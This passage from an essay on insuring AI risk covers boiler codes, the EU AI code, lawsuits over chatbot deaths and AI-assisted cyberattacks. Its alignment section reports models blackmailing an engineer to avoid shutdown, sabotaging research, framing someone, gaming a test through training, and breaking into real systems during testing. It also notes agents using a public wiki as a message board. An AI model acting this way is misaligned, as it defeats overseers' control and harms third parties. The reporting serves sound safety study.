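The formula comes from how shells fail. In a one-inch length of the shell, steam pushes the two halves on either side of the axis apart with a force of P × 2R, and two strips of plate, each with a cross-section of t, hold them together. The stress in the plate is therefore PR/t. The shell tears when that stress reaches the strength of its weakest line, TS × E, so the example boiler should burst at about 611 psi. Dividing this pressure by 5 gives the limit. By the same reasoning, the seams running around the boiler carry only half as much stress as the lengthwise ones, so the rule uses the lengthwise joint.

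An inspector can check every term. The steel mill tests samples of the plate for strength. The inspector can measure the radius and thickness, and work out the joint's efficiency from the rivets. If one-inch holes sit five inches apart, four-fifths of the plate remains between them, so the efficiency is 0.8 as long as the rivets are strong enough. If corrosion has thinned the plate to 0.4 inches, the limit falls to about 98 psi. The insurer can then require the owner to reset the safety valve, and check on a later visit whether the owner did.

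Iowa's rules also deal with flaws an inspector can't see, such as a cavity inside a welded seam that looks sound. If the builder did not X-ray the weld and heat-treat it to relieve stress, the owner may not run the boiler above 15 psi, however thick its plates are.

### What the European code asks of developers

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as independent experts, with contributions from companies, researchers and others. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". In practice, it places duties on frontier developers but not on deployers.

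Its ten commitments come down to five kinds of work.

| Work | What the developer must do | What it largely decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Evaluate each model for four named dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and any others it finds | Which tests to run |
| Set thresholds | Define measurable levels of risk and state which are acceptable | Where the levels lie |
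| Mitigate | Add safeguards until the risk is acceptable, and protect the model's weights from theft | Which safeguards to use |
| Report | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a report on each model and prompt notice of serious incidents | How to argue that the model is safe enough |
| Organise | Assign responsibility for managing risk, with enough staff, money and computing power | How to divide the work |

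The third column lists most of the matters that the boiler code settles with numbers. Suppose one developer adds safeguards once a model scores 60 percent on a test of dangerous virology, and another waits until 80 percent. Both could comply with the EU code if they explained their choice. Nobody can say how much more likely an attack becomes when a model's score rises from 60 to 80 percent, so an insurer couldn't say which developer deserved the lower premium.

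The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, which would have given companies numerical targets, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. It said not to expect them in the final version. Methods were changing every few months, so a fixed target might have been out of date before the code took effect.

Some parts are more concrete. A developer has two to 15 days to first report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The security measures include encrypting a model's weights, which an inspector can check much as a boiler inspector checks a valve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard that could shape what people expect of frontier developers elsewhere.

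### Who signed, and what happens to those who break the rules

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, the law that the code supports, and show the AI Office in some other way that they do.

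Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model or have others test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a recall, it would normally hold talks in which the developer can offer commitments that then become binding.

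The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not already been talking to the office informally.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and an early incident tested that duty. On September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, but the Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. The AI Office mostly depends on developers to report what their agents have done.

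The boiler code began with precise rules but no legal force, whereas the European code has had legal backing from the start. But regulators can enforce only what the European code contains, and they can punish a developer much more easily for skipping an evaluation than for choosing a poor threshold.

The EU code is still useful to an insurer, because a frontier developer that has signed it must already write a safety framework and a report on each model. An insurer could ask for both before quoting a price. It could also ask for the developer's incident reports, as it could for those that California requires.

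### The White House accord

The United States has relied on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

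The accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

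Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. They are also due a month before the standards, which is awkward. Even then, they may be checking six companies, each against its own internal rules. A boiler inspector could fail a boiler that its maker thought was good, because the limit came from a code that the maker could not rewrite alone.

The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed the European code. It also lets outside auditors into companies that no American law requires to admit them. If the auditors publish comparable findings, someone could eventually use them to write a common standard.

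### Does AI have settled engineering rules?

AI has a few safeguards around the model, such as the transaction limits and restricted permissions in AIUC-1. Like a boiler's safety valve, they contain the damage regardless of why the model misbehaves.

Much less is settled about how to train a model to behave well in the first place. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct one serious fault. In a test with a fictional scenario, an AI model working for a company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the study, *Teaching Claude why*.

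The researchers trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22 percent |
| About 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in very similar situations | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its ethics | about 3 percent |
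| Nearly three times as many of those | about 1 percent |
| A much smaller set in which the model advises people on their own dilemmas | about 1 percent |
| The same advice, without a final step that rewrote the answers | 19 percent |

These are large improvements, and every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the time of the study scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But the researchers had to find what worked by trial and error. They were surprised that thousands of examples so close to the test helped so little, and they don't fully understand why some other methods did better. By contrast, a boiler maker who doubles the thickness of a plate knows beforehand that the allowed pressure will double.

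The study also shows why an insurer can't simply write a test into the policy. Training on situations like the test improved the model's score but did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it. An insurer that offered a discount for passing the blackmail test might mostly be paying developers to train models to pass it.

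Good results on one fault are weak evidence about others. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models being tested without their cyber safeguards had broken into real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames these incidents, and a similar one at the UK's AI Security Institute, partly on poor operational security. It also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

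Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on documents they had seen earlier. A rule that prescribed only the final training would therefore not determine a model's values. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The team also warned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so an inspector who reads a model's stated reasoning may see less than before.

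However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained for, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. If such fixes keep working on new models, engineers could turn some of them into written rules within a few years.

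But all ten faults already had public tests that could measure them. Faults of that kind are probably more common in deployers' everyday losses than in a frontier developer's worst case. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing on its own to act catastrophically, and that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. An insurer could accept both judgments and still have no precaution to prescribe against the danger from later models.

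### Rules that came before full understanding

The European code prescribes a process, which is a reasonable approach. Other dangerous industries use such rules, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the code's duties on roles, resources and risk culture reflect good practice in those industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require each offshore operator to identify its own hazards and show the regulator how it controlled them. British waters have not had a platform disaster on that scale since. American nuclear operators also let INPO grade their management as well as their equipment.

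Those industries, however, had existing engineering rules. An offshore operator writing its safety case could apply and combine existing standards for pipes, valves and pressure vessels, some of them descended from the boiler code. A frontier AI developer following the European process has far less established knowledge to draw on.

Boiler engineers also worked with incomplete knowledge. In 1914 they had no good explanation for some of the cracks that formed beside rivets, which chemists later traced to alkaline water. The safety factor of 5 was partly a judgment about how much could go wrong without being noticed. With it, a plate 40 percent weaker than its test certificate stated would still hold three times the allowed pressure. ASME later lowered the factor as steel and inspection improved.

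The European code also calls for developers to leave a safety margin. A boiler's margin is the ratio of its bursting pressure to its maximum working pressure, and an engineer can measure the bursting pressure by destroying a few boilers. An AI developer can measure a model's score on a dangerous task but not the score at which a disaster would follow, so it cannot tell whether its margin is large enough.

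Iowa's rule keeps a boiler's pressure low until someone has X-rayed its welds, without estimating how strong they are. This suggests that a code can limit how a system is used until it has been tested. Insurers could similarly cover a deployer's untested agent only if it can't spend much money or change important records. For frontier developers, the limits would have to cover internal use of a new model as well as its release, because a model can break into outside systems while its developer is still testing it.

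## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths: proving who caused the harm

A frontier developer could break a rule in the European code and still owe an injured person nothing, unless that person can show that the breach caused the injury. Liability insurers depend on the same proof, because they pay damages only if the policyholder legally owes them. They usually pay for the defence lawyers either way. Suppose a family sues for $10 million. The expected damages are $1 million if the policyholder has a 10 percent chance of losing, and $6 million if the chance is 60 percent. An insurer can't estimate that chance with much confidence until courts have decided some cases.

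Hartford paid for a customer's burst boiler regardless of who was at fault, so it needed to know the cause only to prevent future explosions. A liability insurer also needs to know the cause to work out what it owes.

Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are the first large test of these rules for generative AI. Most are against companies that both develop a chatbot and offer it to the public, so these cases avoid some of the disputes that arise when a deployer builds on another company's model. None appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

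### What courts mean by cause

A defendant's conduct usually isn't a factual cause of harm that would have occurred without it. When several causes combine, California courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

Almost any event has countless factual causes. Under the doctrine of proximate cause, courts hold people responsible only for harm that is closely enough connected to what they did, which often means harm they could have foreseen. When school districts sued social media companies over the cost of students' mental health problems, the companies argued that the injuries were "too remote or attenuated", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* (2024).

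An intervening act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Suppose a builder leaves a hole in the pavement and a crowd knocks a pedestrian into it. The builder should have expected crowds, so he probably remains liable. But if a stranger deliberately throws someone into the hole, a court may decide that the stranger's act broke the chain of causation.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. The main exceptions involve hospitals and others that had custody of the person and could have intervened. A chatbot company has no such custody, so it has a strong argument that it did not legally cause the death, even before a court considers the chat messages.

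### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a character urged him to "come home" to it.

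Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, failure to warn and strict product liability, which requires showing that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that her allegations were true, so it decided only whether they would support her claims if she proved them.

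The defendants' broadest argument was that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Such cases might continue even if a court later rules that the output is speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the law does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

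The defendants also argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. The judge separated the app's design from what the characters said, and allowed the claims that concerned design. Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and had no way to report problems or block indecent content. The distinction between design and speech is useful to an insurer because an inspector can check for age controls far more easily than for harmful ideas.

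Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. The judge found another basis for a duty because the app's release had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

Several of the claims, including failure to warn, depended on causation. Under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the person never read the warning label or already knew of the danger, because a better warning would have changed nothing. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and the judge found this sufficient.

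Google had not released the app, but it remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, which later supplied computing power tailored to the app. She also alleged that building the model into the app made the app defective and caused Sewell's death. The judge wrote that copying technology Google had made public would not have been enough. A developer that only publishes a model may therefore face less legal risk than one that helps a customer build it into a product.

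In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, though the agreements still needed final terms and court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April. No jury considered whether the app caused Sewell's death. Eric Goldman, a law professor, suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like the one in this case might give families false hope, or that such suits might instead overwhelm the AI industry, and the settlement did not resolve which.

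### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they said in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

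In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said the same chat history showed ChatGPT directing Adam more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). TechSpot reported that OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users were banned from requesting advice about suicide and were not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI also questioned whether "any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

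OpenAI's argument from its terms of use looks weak for two reasons. American law generally lets minors cancel contracts, and Adam was 16. A company that bans a use has also shown that it foresaw that use, and if its monitoring system flagged the messages, it will struggle to call them unforeseeable. OpenAI's argument about factual cause is harder to answer, because a jury would have to decide what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, and there is no direct evidence of that.

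OpenAI also says ChatGPT is a "software based service", not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend mainly on causation.

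In February 2026 a judge combined Raine with 11 other cases for joint handling in San Francisco and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported this step and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The cases were still in progress when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on them in December.

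Combining the cases also makes an insurer's losses more correlated. The families' lawyers expected OpenAI to use the same defences in every case, so one ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could change the value of all of them at once.

### More cases, and victims who never used the chatbot

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and four more people or families filed suits that their lawyers expect to join the San Francisco cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may reach different conclusions. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. Consumer protection laws often let a state win on such a claim without proving what caused any particular death, so OpenAI could lose money in these cases without insurers learning much about causation.

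In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI over the same conversation with ChatGPT. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause his estate's suit, reasoning that the state case would not settle all of its claims, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

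Adams's estate has some advantages over the Raines because Adams did not misuse ChatGPT or agree to its terms. But her son's crime came between the chatbot's words and her death, so her estate has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen violence against someone other than the user. OpenAI is contesting the same point over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

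Suits over social media, which raise similar questions, reached a jury first. In November 2025 a California judge sent three of them to trial, the first due to begin in January 2026 (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). The judge rejected the companies' argument that they were shielded by Section 230, a law protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Chatbot companies would find that defence even harder to use, because their own models write the messages.

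Even a clear ruling on cause may not settle whether an insurer has to pay. The Raines' allegation of "deliberate design choices" supports their case against OpenAI, but an insurer could also use it to argue, as Meta's insurers did, that the harm was not an accident.

### One wrong answer and three parties

Most businesses that deploy AI agents buy the underlying model from someone else, which adds another possible defendant. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer service agent on a frontier developer's model. A customer who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether a cold remedy is safe for her. The agent wrongly says yes, she has a stroke, and her losses come to $2 million. Such a claim is realistic. In October 2026, a family sued OpenAI over a daughter who died after ChatGPT allegedly advised her on reducing her epilepsy medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy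 Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

| Party | What it would try to prove | Records it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the user) | She mentioned her tablets and followed the advice, and the remedy caused the stroke | The conversation, her receipt and her medical records |
| Pharmacy (the deployer) | It had told the agent to pass such questions to a pharmacist, and the model ignored this | The agent's instructions on that day and every earlier change to them |
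| Developer | The pharmacy removed a safeguard or used the model for something the contract forbade | The exact text the model received, the model's version and its earlier test results |

The customer has the best chance of winning a lawsuit against the pharmacy. When Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund rules, a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The developer's liability is less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) discusses a medical chatbot that a company in Southeast Asia builds on an American model, and finds it unsettled whether the model's developer would be liable. The pharmacy or the developer could also blame the customer if she ignored a warning on the packet.

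Suppose a court finds the developer 50 percent responsible, the pharmacy 30 percent and the customer 20 percent. Her share of the responsibility reduces her award to $1.6 million. In some American states she could collect all of it from the pharmacy, which would then have to recover the developer's share from the developer.

The contract between the two companies may prevent that. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the past year. If the pharmacy paid $60,000 and the cap covers this kind of claim, the loss is divided as follows.

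| Who bears the loss | Without a cap | With a $60,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Pharmacy | $600,000 | $1,540,000 |
| Customer | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The customer never signed that contract, so the cap doesn't bind her and she could still sue the developer directly. But some contracts also require the deployer to reimburse the developer for such claims. Under one of those, the pharmacy would end up paying the whole $1.6 million.

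With the cap, the company that a court held half responsible pays 3 percent of the loss. This gives it less reason to improve the model, while the pharmacy's insurer pays most of the cost and can't inspect the model's weights or training. Two pharmacies with identical agents could present very different risks to an insurer if their contracts cap the vendor's liability at different amounts. An insurer of deployers therefore needs to read the vendor contract before it sets a premium, and might require a higher cap as a condition of cover. A large chain could probably negotiate one, but a single shop would have to accept the vendor's terms.

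### What chat logs can settle

After a boiler explosion, investigators could usually find the owner, the maker and the broken plate. An engineer could measure the plate and check it for corrosion. But the explosion destroyed much of the evidence, and nobody could run the same boiler again to see whether a thicker plate would have held.

Investigators can rerun an AI agent. Suppose the pharmacy had accidentally deleted the instruction to refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist. An investigator could put the customer's question to the same model 1,000 times with the instruction and 1,000 times without it. If p₀ is the rate of wrong answers with the instruction and p₁ the rate without it, the chance that the deletion caused a particular wrong answer is roughly

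(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the agent gave 20 wrong answers with the instruction and 600 without it, this comes to about 97 percent. Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so the evidence against the pharmacy would be strong. The insurer would also learn which precaution to demand from its other customers.

The test depends on both companies having kept the right records. The pharmacy may have saved the conversation but not the instructions, and the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model before anyone sued. Lawyers may also advise a company to record less, as with data breaches.

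The cause is much harder to prove in deaths by suicide, because investigators can rerun the chatbot but not the person. They could still study large groups of users, but the same formula shows a problem with relying on group figures alone. Suppose that among people with a certain illness, 10 in 100,000 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 15 would with one. The chatbot then causes a third of the deaths, but no family can show that it probably caused their relative's death, so the developer pays nothing. If 25 died with the chatbot, it would cause 60 percent of the deaths, and every family could win. The developer would then pay for all 25 deaths, including the 10 that would have happened anyway. A small change in the evidence could therefore raise an insurer's expected loss from nothing to a very large sum.

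Courts also rely on evidence about the individual, which chat logs can provide. The logs show when a user first mentioned suicide, how the chatbot replied and whether the company's systems detected it. Few earlier product cases had such detailed evidence. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes these conversations persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

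But in Raine both sides rely on the same logs. The parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide and OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help, and both counts could be right. The logs record what the chatbot told Adam, but they can't show how much the chatbot's words influenced him or what people around him said to him.

Tran is pessimistic about AI in general, arguing that opaque models and long supply chains undermine the law's assumption that someone can trace a cause. This seems too pessimistic about a deployer's ordinary mistakes. If companies keep good records, a wrong refund or a wrong answer about medicine should be easier to trace than most losses that insurers already cover. Causation will probably remain an obstacle where the harm comes about through a person's state of mind or someone else's crime, which would include some of the worst possible harms from frontier models.

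### Europe shifts the burden of proof

Lawmakers can also make causation easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts will not need to decide whether a chatbot app is a product or a service, a question argued in American cases.

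An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive lets a court presume some of this.

- It presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or sells a product that obviously malfunctions in normal use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
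- It can presume either or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption with evidence. In the pharmacy case, if the customer showed that a defect had probably led to the wrong answer, the companies might have to prove otherwise. She would not need to explain how the model worked.

Under the directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes an injured person, although caps agreed between a developer and a deployer can still determine which of them finally pays. If a defect contributed to the harm, someone else's act doesn't reduce the company's liability, but the injured person's own fault can. The defence based on an intervening act is therefore weaker in Europe, but OpenAI could still make its argument about misuse.

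The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm to individuals, but not a business's financial losses from its AI agent's mistakes. Its preamble states that information is not a product. A developer could therefore argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, and a court would then have to separate design from content, much as the judge in Garcia did. Developers update their chatbots constantly, so the parties may also dispute whether a given version is a new product under the directive.

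The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the EU never adopted it. The United States has no comparable federal law, and states still decide most of these questions.

The presumptions raise insurers' expected losses by making developers and deployers more likely to have to pay, but they also make good records more valuable to the companies that keep them. While an American company may worry that its logs will help the person suing it, a European court could presume that a company's product was defective if the company refused to hand over logs it had. A company that kept no logs would have nothing to withhold, but it would also have little evidence to rebut the other presumptions. An insurer could therefore reasonably require its European customers to keep detailed logs, and the insurer's own lawyers would have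 less reason to object.

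## AI-assisted cyberattacks: deliberate misuse as an insured loss

In the autumn of 2026, attackers used AI agents to break into the computers of businesses and governments in several countries. Unlike the harm in the chatbot lawsuits, this harm was deliberate. Deliberate harm fails the sixth condition, that losses be accidental, but insurers have long covered some kinds of crime. They ask who intended the loss and whether the cover gives anyone a reason to cause it.

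### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to make cyberattacks more common even though it could not yet see a rise. In late September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Experts still had not seen one when the agency launched its annual report on November 3 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the increase had apparently begun weeks before anyone could measure it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

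Japan has better figures because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold in early October. These counts leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers.

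On December 5, the FBI warned of "largely automated" attacks on organisations around the world since at least October, but it named no victims and gave no count (FBI, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

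Nobody has established how many of these attacks depended on AI. Nippon.com reports only that AI probably helped in many of the Japanese breaches. *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) says that clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May. The head of Marsh's North American cyber practice thought AI played a part in "a significant number". If AI caused the whole increase, it caused 57 of the 105 incidents, or 54 percent. Attackers may have used AI in some of the other 48, but those would probably have happened anyway.

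The NCSC found that the AI tools exploited no new weaknesses. They worked faster and more thoroughly than human attackers and cost little to run. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, so insurers already know much of what to demand from potential victims.

### How cyber insurers have responded

Claims records up to 2025 gave little warning of AI-assisted attacks. The insurer Coalition received claims at a fairly steady rate from 2022 to 2025, according to Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*. The exception was claims for crime involving hijacked email accounts, which became 30 percent more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Coalition has also looked at fraud that uses faked video. In one 2026 claim, an employee sent $190,000 to criminals after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive.

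American insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). But the number of policies rose by 33 percent, so claims per policy fell by about 10 percent. Some of the new policies probably ran for only part of the year, which would exaggerate that fall.

Cyber insurance prices have hardly reacted to the rise in attacks. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that cyber rates fell by 4 percent worldwide and stayed flat in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, which ended before October's surge. *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects that US rates may rise in the second half of 2027, about a year after the attacks began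 to increase. Insurers are, however, looking more closely at customers' AI-related cyber risks before offering cover.

Many cyber policies exclude state-sponsored attacks. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, an open-source AI tool built for security testing. An insurer therefore can't tell from traces of ARTEX in a victim's network whether the exclusion applies.

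The surge has also shown that losses can be correlated without shared software, because victims depend on the same limited supply of incident-response firms. These firms, which help victims contain an attack and recover from it, have been turning customers away, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026). The Israeli firm Sygnia reached its limit on October 29. A victim that waits longer for help is likely to lose more, so separate attacks can make each other's claims more expensive.

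### Whose intention counts

An insurer won't pay for harm that its own customer meant to cause. Such cover would let customers do deliberate damage at the insurer's expense, and many legal systems forbid it. American general liability policies usually exclude injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The standpoint matters because an event can be deliberate for the person who causes it but accidental for the insured. For example, a fire policy can pay a warehouse owner for arson by a stranger, but not for arson the owner committed.

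The rule is harder to apply to companies, because they act through people. Crime insurance can cover an employer's loss when a clerk steals from it, but if the chief executive plans a fraud against customers, the insurer will usually treat the intention as the company's own.

A frontier developer whose model helps a criminal has not intended the crime, so its liability policy could pay if a victim proved that the developer's safeguards were negligent. That changes if the developer knows that a customer is a criminal and keeps serving him, because it then expects the harm. An insurer could also contest a claim by arguing, as Meta's insurers successfully did, that harm from a deliberate design is not an accident. Or it could explicitly exclude strangers' crimes from the policy, as insurers often exclude assaults when they cover nightclubs.

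### Which insurer pays

Suppose a software company runs a hospital's appointment agent on a frontier developer's model. A criminal uses a second developer's model to plan an attack, gets in through the agent, and steals patient records. The hospital loses $3 million.

| Whose insurer | What would make it pay | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's (victim) | The policy covers data theft, with or without AI | A low limit or a state-attack exclusion |
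| The software company's (deployer) | The hospital proves that poor security in the agent let the thief in | An AI exclusion, or a contract that caps liability |
| The second developer's | The hospital proves which model the thief used, and that negligent safeguards helped cause the theft | Missing evidence, or a ruling that the thief's crime broke the chain of causation |

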